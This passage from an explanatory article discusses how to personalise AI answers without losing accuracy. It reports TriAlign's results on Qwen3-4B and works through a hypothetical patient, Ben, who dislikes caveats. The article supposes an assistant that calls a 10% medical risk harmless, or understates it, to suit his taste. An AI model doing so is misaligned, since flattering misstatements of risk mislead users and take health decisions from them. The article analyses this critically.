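correctness + a · fit with the group's style − b · |correctness − average correctness of all eight|,

where a and b set the importance of style and consistency. The penalty for inconsistency would be useless alone, because eight identical wrong answers incur no penalty at all. The method also favours a high product of the groups' total rewards. Rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same sum as 0.5 and 0.5, but their product is 0.09 instead of 0.25, so helping the worse-off group counts for more.

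Nguyen and colleagues used the resulting responses to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The table shows its results before and after training, with prompts that stated the style the user wanted. The gap is average accuracy minus accuracy for the worst-served group.

| Test | Accuracy | Gap | Fit with requested style |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 (mathematics) | 32.8% → 46.7% | 6.1 → 3.3 points | 69.1% → 69.9% |
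| StereoSet (social stereotypes) | 31.7% → 78.8% | 10.0 → 1.5 points | 74.4% → 79.1% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 75.2% → 83.1% | 8.1 → 7.4 points | 69.1% → 69.7% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 73.0% → 85.3% | 1.1 → 0.8 points | 69.1% → 75.5% |

The untrained model solved 47.7% of the mathematics problems when the prompt didn't state a style, but only 32.8% when it did. The trained model's score fell much less, from 51.1% to 46.7%. The very large gain on StereoSet is less impressive because the training data included questions from the same source. On MMLU-Pro, the gap between groups hardly shrank, and several simpler methods left a smaller gap.

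One of these simpler methods answers the question without any information about the user, then rewrites the answer in the user's style. It solved 48.2% of the mathematics problems, slightly more than TriAlign, but matched the requested style only 18% of the time. Settling the facts before considering a user's tastes seems sound, but this way of doing it lost most of the personalisation.

The evidence for TriAlign concerns groups defined by traits such as gender and social class, not individuals with their own ratings. Language models created the users, GPT-4o judged the style, and the researchers trained only one small model. The test questions also have right or wrong answers, whereas a blood test result often has several possible explanations.

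### A user who dislikes caveats

Ben asks what his blood test means, and he has consistently given low ratings to answers full of "may", "might" and "consult a professional". Gârbacea says it is legitimate to prefer either acknowledged uncertainty or confident answers, but also that accuracy must stay the same for everyone. These principles conflict if Ben would like an answer that is more confident than the evidence supports.

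Suppose there is a 90% chance that Ben's result is harmless and a 10% chance that he has a condition that needs treatment. A second test would settle it, and missing the condition would be 30 times as bad for him as the inconvenience of the test. The test is worthwhile whenever the probability of the condition is above 1/30, or about 3%. At 10%, the expected harm of skipping it is three times the inconvenience of taking it. An assistant that says "this is harmless" gives Ben the tone he likes, but if he skips the test as a result, he is worse off on average by twice the inconvenience of the test.

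If the probability were 1%, the expected loss from skipping the test would be equivalent to only 0.3 tests. Ben would reasonably skip it whether or not the assistant mentioned the risk, so leaving out the caveat would do little harm, provided the assistant didn't claim to be certain. The assistant can therefore omit caveats he doesn't want, as long as they wouldn't change what he does.

Ben's values still affect the advice. If he hates needles so much that missing the condition would be only five times as bad as another test, the threshold rises to 20%, and skipping the test becomes reasonable. But the risk is still 10%, and a system that told him it was 2% because he dislikes bad news would take the decision away from him.

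Ben's ratings can't enforce this boundary. A low score for a hedged answer doesn't show whether he disliked the repetition or the information, and a personalised reward model could learn to penalise both. TriAlign's measure of truth could also miss the problem, because it might count both "probably harmless" and "certainly harmless" as correct. A developer would have to set the probabilities before the system consults his profile, then check that the rewriting hasn't changed them.

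Average ratings may not fall much. In PRISM-X, opinionatedness had no significant effect on how people rated conversations, though more opinionated models ranked first slightly more often. The trait covers hedging in general, so these findings are only indirect evidence about hedging on medical risks, and Ben's preferences differ from the average. But an honest answer doesn't need many caveats. The assistant can write, "There's a one in ten chance this needs treatment, so repeat the test." If Ben doesn't want to hear probabilities either, it can just tell him to repeat the test. That advice reflects the uncertainty without stating it, whereas calling the result harmless would deny it.
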